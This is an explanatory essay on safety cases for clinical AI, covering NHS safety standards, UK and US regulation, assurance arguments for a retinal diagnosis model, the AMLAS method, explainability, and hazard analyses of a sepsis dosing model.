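The matrix is less helpful because both estimates fall in the "low" row and score 3. Halving or doubling the risk does not change the rating. The useful information is in the arithmetic and the assumptions, which the scores do not show.

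The manufacturer also has to tell the hospital when it retrains the model, because the results from the 300 test patients and the hospital's month of testing apply only to the old version. Both organisations then have to reassess the hazard. This is manageable for software that changes once a year, but hard when a supplier updates a model every few weeks.

### What people who use the standards report

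NHS England has been reviewing both standards since December 2024 but has not yet replaced the 2018 versions. Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) lists the risks of AI among the reasons for the review. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and NHS England will publish a summary of the responses before it proposes changes.

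Between January and July 2025 it also held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. All of the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements, but with the effort varying with the risk, as it does for medical devices. They considered current ways of securing compliance insufficient, and asked for better tracking, clearer consequences and closer links with inspections. All of them identified gaps, including AI and interactions between complex systems, and thought monitoring after deployment needed strengthening. NHS England now says that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI and machine learning. NHS guidance on AMLAS covers part of that gap for learned components.

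These findings are useful as a list of problems, but they don't show how often the standards are followed. Many of the participants make their living from work under the standards, including clinical safety officers, whose appointment the standards require. Their complaints are more persuasive than their support because they had less reason to exaggerate the complaints.

Safehand, a firm that runs more than 25 training courses a year, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) wide disagreement over two columns in NHS England's hazard log template, "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". Suppose pharmacists already check orders before the penicillin alert is introduced. One team counts those checks as an existing control and rates the initial risk with them in place. Another rates the initial risk as if there were no pharmacists and then lists the checks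 as a control, which makes the new system's safety measures look more effective than they are. A third team might rate the initial risk with the checks in place and then also credit them with reducing it, which counts them twice.

*DCB0129 DCB0160 version 2*, by the consultancy 8fold Governance, points out that DCB0129 derives from an earlier version of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Many safety officers nevertheless treat the two as separate, so a manufacturer that has done the work for one has to repeat it for the other. 8fold Governance would like the device risk file to form the core of the NHS submission, with a short annex for British requirements. That would save effort, though the annex would still have to list the controls that the manufacturer expects the hospital to supply. The 2026 consultation asked whether other standards should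 replace DCB0129 and DCB0160 altogether, although the focus groups had concluded that no existing standard could do so adequately.

### Does writing a safety case make people overconfident?

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them are prone to confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. They notice the tests that went well and find reasons to discount the rest. Leveson proposed asking engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead.

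The loss of an RAF Nimrod is the standard example of a safety case that missed serious design flaws. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had led work on a safety case for the Nimrod fleet a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that this work had been the best chance to discover the flaws behind the fire. The people doing it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They left many hazards open or unclassified, and the work was still signed off.

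We cannot judge from one disaster how often this happens. Investigators examined the Nimrod's safety case because the aircraft was lost, and nobody examines safety cases that led to a repair with the same care. The mechanism is still plausible in health care, because a supplier that has already sold its product to a hospital and a hospital that has already announced the launch both want the report finished.

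The NHS standards partly avoid Leveson's objection because they begin with hazards. Someone filling in a hazard log is looking for ways the system could hurt a patient. The bias can return when the same person then rates the risks, because changing the likelihood of a catastrophic hazard from "low" to "very low" lowers its score from an unacceptable 4 to a 3, which the organisation may be able to accept.

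Defenders of safety cases have two main replies. One is that someone with no stake in the result should read the argument and look for flaws in it. The hospital's safety officer does some of this for the manufacturer, as the weekend problem showed. But the Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and the review found that it had not done this job properly. A reviewer needs time, expertise and the power to refuse approval, and a small GP practice that buys a learned model is unlikely to have anyone with the expertise.

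The other reply is to write the doubts into the argument. The 2021 version of the GSN standard includes a way to draw a challenge to a claim, which the author then has to answer or leave visibly unanswered. For the penicillin alert, a challenge might read: "The 300 test patients came from hospitals with typed letters, and ours are scanned." The hospital could answer it with the month of testing on its own records. This makes doubts harder to forget, but a team that believes its product is safe may not raise any. I think the two replies therefore work best together, with outsiders raising doubts and the notation recording them.

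### The United States and the European Union

American regulators expect a safety case only for some devices. The clearest example is the infusion pump, which delivers drugs or fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps, some involving deaths. Its 2014 guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, recommends that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case when seeking clearance for a new or significantly changed pump.

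The main question in American law about decision-support software is whether it is a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded software from that category if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or with other medical knowledge, such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

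In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read this exclusion narrowly and treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a set of options, as a device. But under the January 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Under these rules the original penicillin alert is probably exempt, because it cites an allergy entry that the prescriber can open. The learned alert probably is not, because it shows only a probability. Its manufacturer could try to qualify for the exclusion by displaying the old clinic letter next to the warning. That would help the prescriber, but the letter, like reasons that a language model writes after its recommendation, may have had little influence on the result. The exclusion also assumes that clinicians will make the checks that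 the software allows. Automation bias is a reason to doubt this, and the NHS approach at least requires somebody to write down why they expect clinicians to check.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a class that needs outside assessment. Manufacturers must document how they manage risk, but they need not do so in a safety case. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the European Commission has consulted on which systems count as high-risk, and that the trade body MedTech Europe is worried about devices that mix written rules with AI.

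### The National Commission's recommendations

British medical device law is separate from the two NHS standards. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees which devices manufacturers may sell, and a hospital then applies DCB0160 before using one. Software outside device law, including some AI scribes, can still need an NHS safety case.

In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent commission, chaired by Alastair Denniston, an NHS consultant, to advise on how the law should treat AI. Its remit covered accountability, clinical practice and how organisations manage AI, as well as devices. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026)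 accepted all of them on 6 October.

MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the two proposals that matter most for safety cases. The first is staged authorisation, which the Commission compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the manufacturer would receive fuller authorisation once the model had performed safely in real use. The second is continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life, instead of one-off approval. The Commission also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about particular devices, and the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers.

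Several other recommendations support these two. Susannah Jury and Issy Peacock, lawyers writing on Mondaq, highlight recommendation 6, on predetermined change control plans. In these plans, which the FDA already uses, the manufacturer states in advance which changes it may make to a model and within what limits. Recommendation 18 is for standard ways to report and share performance information. Under recommendation 28, contracts would state whether the manufacturer or the hospital must supply each risk control.

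According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission made the point about contracts because front-line staff should not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". In the illustration, for example, the manufacturer relied on pharmacist checks in its argument, but it neither paid for them nor knew whether they took place. A contract could at least bring out that disagreement before the system is used on the first patient.

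HTN also reports the Commission's concern that many manufacturers declare their own AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk class of device, which leaves regulators knowing little about the risks. The Commission thinks some of these products may need more oversight before anyone uses them. It also wants lighter treatment where the evidence shows that the risk is low, and clarity about which low-risk decision-support tools are not devices. The industry body techUK, which published *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, welcomed this last point.

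HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards, and that 65% saw a need for more surveillance once products are on the market. Two-thirds of industry respondents said the framework restricts innovation, according to techUK. People with complaints are more likely to answer a call for evidence, so these percentages probably overstate discontent among clinicians and companies in general.

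The government's acceptance has not yet changed the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the MHRA will publish draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026. By spring 2027 it will consult on how to classify software and AI devices, and publish a full timetable. The MHRA has committed only to exploring the options for staged authorisation.

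### Trying out the rules in the AI Airlock

The MHRA already has a programme for testing such ideas, called AI Airlock. In this regulatory sandbox, manufacturers and regulators work together on real products to find where the existing rules fall short. The MHRA runs it with the Department of Health and Social Care, the NHS AI Team and the bodies that assess medical devices. It began with a pilot in 2024, and the government has since allocated it £1.2 million a year for 2026 to 2029.

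The MHRA reports that the pilot showed risk management must address problems specific to AI, for example by grounding a model's answers in verified clinical information. The pilot also suggested a need for better explanations of recommendations, and for monitoring after release to detect changes in performance and over-reliance by users.

The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and produced seven case studies. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* states that it is not formal guidance, so a manufacturer cannot rely on it to show what the regulator will accept. Applications for a third phase opened with the government's response. The third phase focuses on monitoring devices in clinical use, according to *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026), a Portuguese-language news report that draws on Reuters.

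The MHRA's *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched* describes a separate scheme in London that comes closer to staged authorisation. Up to ten manufacturers will deploy their devices in live clinical settings under the regulator's oversight while collecting evidence of safety and effectiveness.

### What would change in a safety case

Under staged authorisation, the top claim would start narrow and widen later. The manufacturer might first argue that the penicillin alert is safe enough for ten named hospitals, for one year, with a pharmacist independently checking every order, rather than that it is acceptably safe for adult inpatients across the NHS. The narrower claim is much easier to support, because the pharmacists limit the harm from failure modes that nobody has listed.

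The first stage would also produce better evidence for the next one. Ten hospitals with 200 dangerous orders a year each would provide 2,000. If the alert missed none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate would fall from 1% to about 0.15% (3/2,000). The evidence about prescribers would be weaker, because people who know that a pharmacist is checking every order and a regulator is watching may behave differently once both stop. The claim that prescribers still check for themselves would need fresh evidence at every stage.

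Monitoring adds the claim that somebody will notice if the system gets worse and act before many patients are harmed. A single hospital would struggle to support this claim. If the alert's miss rate there doubled from 1% to 2%, it would miss four dangerous orders a year instead of two. With an average of two, chance produces four or more misses in about one year in seven, so the hospital could not tell that anything had changed. Across ten hospitals, misses would rise from 20 to 40, which chance would almost never produce. The recommendation on sharing information is therefore essential to the claim, because no single hospital can support it with its own data.

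The hospitals also have to find cases where the alert should have appeared but didn't. Nobody records these cases if the patient has no reaction, or has one that staff attribute to the infection. A monitoring plan therefore needs a check that does not depend on the alert, such as having pharmacists review a random sample of orders for which no warning appeared.

Change control plans also alter the argument. The manufacturer of the alert might promise to retrain the model every three months, to leave the list of drugs alone, and to release a new version only if it passes a fixed set of tests. The safety case then has to show that any version the procedure allows will be acceptable, including versions that do not exist yet. The fixed tests are the weak point, since they cover only the kinds of failure their writers thought of. Surveillance of devices in use could partly remedy this, because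 a miss found on a ward in May could become a test that the June version has to pass. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026) record that members agreed in March 2026 on the need to consider how such surveillance fits into these plans.

All of this shifts some of the work of finding hazards from the team that lists them before launch to the people who monitor the system afterwards. These people will find some hazards that nobody listed, though usually after a patient has been exposed to one. It is uncertain whether the NHS has enough of them. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the charity that was the Commission's research partner, said that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

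## Retinal scans: an argument pattern for a diagnostic model

Under all of these rules, a manufacturer must still work out how to argue that a learned model is good enough for its first patients. Picardi and Habli (2019), at the University of York, tried this on an existing system for sorting eye patients by urgency, and drew the argument in GSN in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*. The same year, they and two colleagues published a reusable template, or pattern, for diagnostic systems. They call the result an assurance case, a broader term than safety case, because it can also cover properties such as performance and cost-effectiveness.

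### The system and its test

The system reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use reflected near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional picture of the retina. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes how the AI company DeepMind developed the system with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. For each patient, it recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

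The model consists of two neural networks in sequence. The first turns the scan into a map that labels each point as a type of healthy tissue, a sign of disease or a fault in the image. The second takes only this map as input and produces a referral and a list of likely diagnoses. Its developers trained the first network on 877 scans partly labelled by hand, and the second on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, labelled with diagnoses and referrals.

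The main test used 997 other patients. The team determined the correct referral for each from later clinical records, which showed the patient's eventual diagnosis. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same patients twice, at least two weeks apart. In one session they had only the scan, as the software did, and in the other they also had a photograph of the retina and the clinical notes.

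The system chose the wrong referral for 55 patients, or 5.5%. With only the scan, the two best specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% of patients. Chance could explain the difference between those two and the system, but the other six experts did significantly worse than the system. The system never recommended observation only for a patient who needed urgent referral.

### The argument, with a defeater for each claim

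Picardi and Habli noticed that their arguments for the two networks had the same structure. The top claim is about performance, with the test results as evidence. It has six items of context: the technology, the clinical setting, the benchmark, and the data for training, validation and testing. GSN does not require support for context, so a reader can easily accept a description of the training data without questioning it. Picardi and Habli want reviewers to question the link between each item and the top claim, which is easier when the links are written out as claims.

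**The scans come from the setting where the hospital will use the system.** They were taken at 32 Moorfields sites in and around London. Picardi and Habli limit their claims to the referral pathway at Moorfields because they had no evidence about other places. A new scanner is a defeater for this claim. When De Fauw and colleagues tried the system on scans from 116 patients taken with another manufacturer's machine, the error rate was 46.6%. They added 152 scans from that machine to the first network's training data and left the second network unchanged, and the error rate fell to 3.4%. On a third make of scanner, the error rate was 16.4% before retraining and 9.8% after the team added six labelled scans. A hospital could not have predicted this from the result for the 997 patients. It could invalidate the whole argument by replacing its scanners, even if the software stayed the same.

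The argument assumes, without giving a reason, that matching expert clinicians is good enough. Picardi and Habli acknowledge that there is no consensus on how good a medical model must be, and they ask whether equalling humans is an acceptable argument. One defeater is that an error rate treats all mistakes alike. A system would have the same 5.5% error rate whether it sent 55 routine patients to an urgent clinic, which would waste appointments, or sent 55 urgent patients home, which could cause some of them to lose their sight. De Fauw and colleagues partly answered this by having clinicians assign penalty points to each kind of wrong diagnosis, and the system had a lower average penalty than any of the experts. The system never made the worst mistake, sending an urgent patient home, but the test included only 252 urgent patients. By the rough rule used for the penicillin alert, the true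 rate of that mistake could be as high as 1.2% (3/252).

**The benchmark is fair.** The defeater for this claim is that clinicians in these clinics normally have the patient's history, which the scan-only session withheld. When the experts also had the notes and photographs, the system clearly outperformed only three of the eight, instead of six. A safety case should use this second comparison, which is still a strong result.

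**The training and test data are adequate.** De Fauw and colleagues focused on 53 diagnoses. If the 997 test patients were spread evenly over them, each diagnosis would have about 19 patients, and the system could get all 19 right and still have a true error rate of about 15%. Rare conditions would have even fewer patients. The system can therefore score well overall while usually missing a particular disease.

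Picardi and Habli claim that the first network produces tissue maps that do not depend on the scanner, and they cite scores of 99.21 and 99.93 out of 100 on the two machines as evidence. In De Fauw and colleagues' results, these scores measure how well the complete system separates urgent patients from the rest, in the second case after retraining. They are indirect evidence about the maps, because a map with a mistake can still lead to the right referral. The maps also became independent of the scanner only after the first network was trained on scans from both machines.

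Picardi and Habli acknowledge that their argument does not directly address patient safety. It starts from what the developers measured, whereas a safety argument has to start from the ways a patient could be harmed and work out from those what the developers should measure.

### AMLAS

The York group took that step in its later work. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, extended the patterns beyond medicine. The complete method followed in February 2021, when Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process that developers can follow while they build a model. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

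| Stage | What the team does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the component, the system around it and the operating context | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translates these into measurable targets for performance and for robustness to changing conditions | Requirements for the model, and a check by experts or simulation that they keep the original meaning |
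| 3. Data management | Specifies and gathers data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Separate data for development, internal testing and verification, with a log of how the team made them |
| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models and selects one | The model, a log of design decisions and the internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model, independently of its developers, on new and deliberately difficult cases | Test results and, for some properties, mathematical proofs |
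| 6. Deployment | Checks that the real hardware, software and inputs match what the developers assumed | A log of assumptions, tests of the integrated system and arrangements for monitoring |

Each stage has its own GSN pattern with blanks to fill in. The top claim in stage 1 is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. It divides into a claim about development, argued in stage 2, and a claim about deployment, argued in stage 6. The lowest claims in stage 2 are that the model meets each of its requirements, and these become the top claims of stage 5, where the test results support them. Stages 3 and 4 add side arguments for trusting the data and the model that the other claims refer to. Picardi and Habli's early pattern left this part as context.

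Suppose clinicians decide that the retinal system may send no more than one in 200 urgent patients home for observation. In stage 2, the team adds that this limit must hold on both types of scanner. By the same rough rule, the team then needs to test about 600 urgent patients per scanner in stage 5 with no such mistake (3/600 = 0.5%), or 1,200 in all. The published test had 252 urgent patients on the first type of scanner. The developers tested the system as far as their data allowed, but under AMLAS the safety requirement determines how much data the team must collect.

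Robustness is harder to specify. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. They list six conditions that could affect recognition, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels. This gives 1,728 combinations, and they want data for every combination that can occur. The list of conditions comes from experts, so any condition they overlook would be missing from the requirements, the training data and the tests.

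The same problem affects the start of the method. The top claim in stage 1 has an attached assumption that earlier safety work correctly identified the component's requirements. AMLAS therefore supports the claims about data and testing in the penicillin example well, but it takes as given the claim that the team has found every credible failure mode. The method can partly correct this, since a surprising failure in verification sends the team back to an earlier stage.

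Developers can prove a few properties mathematically instead of relying on tests of sample cases. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the AMLAS patterns to a model that predicts blood glucose for an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically. They noted that earlier work, including AMLAS, had not produced evidence for a concrete medical application. Some of their requirements came from physiology, for example that insulin lowers glucose and that a meal affects it. They checked the network against such rules using formal verification, which checks a property mathematically over a whole range of inputs. Retinal disease has fewer rules this simple. They also left the claim about deployment undeveloped.

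### What the NHS guidance adds

The NHS has published a supplement for manufacturers, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. Much of it covers work that AMLAS assumes has already been done. Before stage 1, the manufacturer should map the clinical pathway and look for hazards in the technology, the people and the flow of information, if necessary with more than one of the listed techniques, which include HAZOP and SHARD. Clinicians should take part, because engineers and safety specialists are unlikely to find the right hazards by themselves. The resulting requirements should cover human factors such as automation bias.

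The supplement also warns that a model can perform well without being safe, particularly for rare conditions with little data. It tells manufacturers not to assume that records from the hospital where they will sell the system are free of bias, because those records reflect years of changing equipment, staff and procedures. For stage 6, it recommends that the manufacturer and the hospital agree who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it. This matches the division of work between DCB0129 and DCB0160.

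The hardest demand in the guidance concerns "soft constraints", properties such as trust or explainability that cannot be measured by a single number. Manufacturers may add them to the requirements in stage 2, but the guidance acknowledges that their definitions are ambiguous and depend on who is using the word. Engineers, clinicians and safety specialists therefore have to agree on the meaning early in the project. Experience elsewhere suggests this will be difficult. Paterson and colleagues report that the scope and requirements were a significant challenge in an application to sepsis treatment, and they still consider the choice of precise safety metrics an open question.

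### Explanations as evidence

Explainability is the soft constraint that developers of medical AI most often offer as a safeguard. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues describe why conventional safety methods are hard to apply to machine learning. Those methods follow a project from requirements through design to implementation and testing, whereas machine learning cycles between data, algorithms, training and testing. An explanation of what the model has learned might at least give reviewers something to examine in place of a design.

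Explanations can support some claims in a safety case. If a skin-cancer model's explanation highlights the ruler beside a mole, the developers have found a fault that a test on similar photographs would not have revealed. Explanations can also help clinicians decide which cases to check more closely and help investigators after an accident.

The retinal system has an unusually good explanation, because the second network receives only the tissue map. A clinician can therefore look at the same map that determined the referral. This explanation would have been useful with the unfamiliar scanner, where the first network labelled the altered tissue as extra layers of retina. The system runs five versions of that network, and their maps differed greatly on these scans, so a clinician who saw all five would have had good reason to distrust the referral. The two-network design was as accurate as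 a single network that went straight from scan to referral, with an error rate of 5.5% for both.

But the map explains only half of the process. Picardi and Habli point out that the step from the map to the referral remains hidden. They do not develop the claim that clinicians can use the maps effectively.

Even an explanation that completely and accurately describes what the model did would not show that the output is correct for this patient. A heat map that highlights a mole shows where the model found its evidence. It would look much the same if the model had called a melanoma harmless, because the mole is the relevant part of the picture either way.

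Different explanation methods may also give different accounts of what the model did. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) compared methods on 40 photographs of moles and melanomas. Two methods that highlight regions of the image had an average overlap of 0.13, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions). Two that rate the importance of medical concepts agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70, though it was below 0.50 for some images.

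Hagiwara and colleagues propose showing clinicians an agreement score and treating a score of 0.4 or less as a warning. The idea is sensible, but the average overlap they report is 0.13, with a small variance, so at least four images in five must score below 0.4. Clinicians will soon ignore a warning that appears on most images, as they do with drug alerts that fire too often. The paper's own example of a worrying case, an unusual mole that the model confidently called melanoma, scored 0.363, which is nearly three times the average if both figures use the same measure.

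The paper compared the explanations with each other but did not report whether the diagnoses were wrong more often when the explanations disagreed. It acknowledges that several explanation methods can agree because they all reflect the same biased model, and that disagreement does not mean a diagnosis is wrong. An agreement score may be a reason to examine a diagnosis more closely, but a safety case should not count it as evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

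### The clinician's part in the argument

The retinal study compared the system with clinicians but did not measure how clinicians perform when using it, which can differ greatly from how the system performs alone. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the system is wrong for 55 of 1,000 patients, and clinicians review every referral, catch three-quarters of the mistakes and wrongly overrule 2% of the correct recommendations. About 14 of the original mistakes remain and the clinicians add about 19, for a total of 33. If clinicians come to trust the same software and catch only a quarter of its mistakes, about 41 remain and the total rises to 60, which is worse than the system working alone.

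Hagiwara and colleagues studied this part of the problem with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases. The analysts start with the harms they want to prevent, rather than with components that might break, and draw who controls what and who receives which information. They then ask how each action could become dangerous. For a diagnostic tool, the actions include giving a diagnosis, explaining it, asking for clarification, checking the diagnosis and making the final decision.

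Applied to a clinician who checks the retinal system's recommendations, the method might give the following results. The details are an illustration.

| Question | Dangerous action | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| What if the check does not happen? | The clinician accepts "observation only" without opening the scan | The system has been right for weeks |
| What if it happens but goes wrong? | The clinician compares the referral with a tissue map that contains the error | The map is easier to read than the scan |
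| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The clinician reviews the scan after the patient has gone home | A backlog |
| What if it stops too soon? | The clinician looks at three of the scan's 128 slices | A full clinic |

None of the unsafe actions in these rows involves a fault in how the system came to behave as it does, and more test data for the model would not eliminate any of them. Hagiwara and colleagues found 12 such actions, including the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice, and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. They argue that AMLAS and the Picardi pattern help show that the model is safe but do not fully address how clinicians interpret and act on its output.

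That criticism describes the patterns fairly, but there is less disagreement than it seems. Paterson and colleagues say that teams must combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system, and the NHS supplement already calls for requirements on automation bias. The STPA study has the opposite gap, because it excluded poor data and faults in the algorithm by design. A safety case for the retinal system needs both kinds of analysis. In particular, it needs a claim that clinicians notice most wrong referrals, and evidence from a trial in which some of the advice is wrong.

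Hagiwara and colleagues have not yet run a trial with clinicians. Their prototype screen shows confidence and agreement scores, prompts users to reflect, and includes a summary written by a language model. They recognise that clinicians may rely on the summary without reading the explanations behind it. If so, a control meant to reduce automation bias would add to it.

They also overstate how complete their list is. They accept that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, but then say that their structured reasoning covers the full space of relevant interaction failures. Analysts apply STPA's questions to a diagram of the system, so any interaction they left out of the diagram will also be missing from the results.

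Such an omission can come to light during deployment, as it did with a prostate cancer tool that a team assessed with AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues report that hazards emerged that nobody had identified at the design stage. In one, the tool correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue on its map. A test that scored only the diagnosis would have counted this as a success, but a clinician who relied on the map could have underestimated the extent of the disease. The discovery led to a re-evaluation of the hazard analysis on which stage 1 depends.

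## Sepsis treatment: two safety analyses of learned dosing advice

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) and *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) start with the ways a drug dose could harm a patient, whereas the argument for the retinal system started with what its developers had measured. Both teams found that a learned model recommended dangerous doses, retrained it to do so less often, and counted the dangerous recommendations that remained.

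Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, causes an estimated one in five deaths worldwide. The models in these two analyses recommend treatment, unlike software such as the sepsis alert in Epic's hospital record system, which predicts who has sepsis or will soon develop it. Nobody knows the best treatment for each patient, and experienced doctors who read the same chart prescribe quite different doses.

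Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, which sepsis can lower so far that organs fail. Doctors give them alongside intravenous fluids. Too little of either leaves the organs short of blood. Too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke, and too much fluid builds up in the body and can damage organs. The body clears half of any norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so changing the dose has rapid effects. Doctors usually consider a dose high if it exceeds 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and they rarely give more than 1.0.

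Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning that looks for a good sequence of decisions. At each step the model receives a description of the patient's state (s), selects an action (a), which here is a pair of doses, and receives a reward (r), a number whose rules the developers set. The patient then moves to a new state (s′). Training estimates a value Q for each action in each state, which is the total reward to expect if the best available actions follow:

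Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The model then recommends the action with the highest Q, and this rule for choosing actions is called a policy. A sepsis model cannot experiment on patients the way a program learning a board game can play millions of games, so it learns from records of what doctors did and what happened next.

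### From a hazard to a requirement

Jia and colleagues adapted a published model that recommends one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The reward was +15 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −15 if not. Smaller intermediate rewards depended on the SOFA score, which grades organ failure, and on blood lactate, which rises when organs are under stress. The reward did not penalize abrupt dose changes.

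The team first drew the clinical workflow, from screening the patient to the nurse giving the drugs. The doctor writes down a dose, sees the model's recommendation, then makes the final decision. Most advisory systems show their advice first, but Jia and colleagues chose the other order so that a later trial could measure how much the advice changes doctors' minds, including through automation bias. Once the model was trusted enough, they would stop asking doctors to write down a dose first, which would save time but remove the only estimate that the model cannot have influenced.

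Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant then applied the SHARD guide words to the delivery of vasopressors. They found six hazards: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, a wrong dose, a delay, and a sudden change between consecutive doses. They left out the guide word "early" because researchers were still studying whether earlier treatment is better. The rest of the analysis examined sudden changes in dose. A sharp drop can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause an irregular heartbeat or dangerously high blood pressure. Checking one dose at a time could miss this hazard, because each dose may be acceptable by itself.

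The team worked backwards through the workflow and listed 19 possible causes, of which these are examples:

| Part of the workflow | Possible causes of a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Giving the drug | A kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's calculation error |
| Final decision | The doctor does not check the current dose, or accepts a sharp change that the model recommends |
| Model | Too little information about the patient, a coarse reward, an unsuitable cost function, poorly tuned settings, unsuitable training data |
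| Data entering the model | Another patient's test results, a value in the wrong units |

In the penicillin example, the team could no longer complete the column of causes once a learned model replaced the rule. Jia and colleagues completed theirs by listing choices made in development. One of these causes, "unsuitable cost function", covers many faults in training but does not identify the patients for whom the model will recommend a jump in dose.

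Each cause in the model's row became a requirement, below a general one about the model's behaviour:

| Requirement | Content |
|---|---|
| R0 | Sudden changes in the recommended dose are close to clinician practice |
| R1 | The model has enough information about the patient to control sudden changes |
| R2 | The reward reflects the clinical outcome that doctors want |
| R3 | The cost function, the quantity that training minimises, penalises hazardous behaviour |
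| R4 | Developers tune the training settings on separate validation data |
| R5 | The patients in the data meet recognised criteria for sepsis |

Jia and colleagues tested whether the first version of the model met R0 instead of inferring this from R1 to R5, which it was supposed to meet. They used the records of 2,160 patients whom they had kept out of training. They counted a change in dose as large if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which in the model means going from no vasopressor to the highest level, or back, in one step.

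| Who chose the doses | Patients with at least one large jump | Share of 2,160 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original policy | 756 | 35% |
| Modified policy | 170 | 8% |

The original policy recommended a large jump in dose for more than a third of the patients. In GSN terms, the upper claim was false even though the lower claims had seemed true, and only a direct test of the upper claim showed this.

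The team then gave the model the change in dose since the previous step as a new input, and added a term to the cost function that penalises any change above 0.75. The modified policy recommended large jumps in dose for 77.5% fewer patients than the original.

### Is 8% close to clinician practice?

Jia and colleagues conclude that the modified policy meets R0, but on an ordinary reading of "close" it does not. Retraining removed 84% of the gap between the original policy and the clinicians (586 of 696 patients), but the modified policy still recommends a large jump for nearly three times as many patients as the clinicians did. That difference, 110 patients in 2,160, is far too big to be due to chance.

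The question is hard to settle because R0 contains no number. Under AMLAS, teams should set measurable targets before verification. If the team had written "no more than 4% of patients" at the start, 8% would have been a clear failure, and the team would have had to retrain the model again or defend a looser target. Setting the standard after seeing the result risks the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about.

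Matching the clinicians' rate of dose jumps would not have been enough to show that the model was safe either. A doctor may raise the dose sharply because the patient's blood pressure is collapsing, so many of the clinicians' 60 jumps may have been good decisions. A model could recommend jumps for exactly 3% of patients but choose the wrong patients. Specialists would have to read the 170 records and judge whether each jump made sense.

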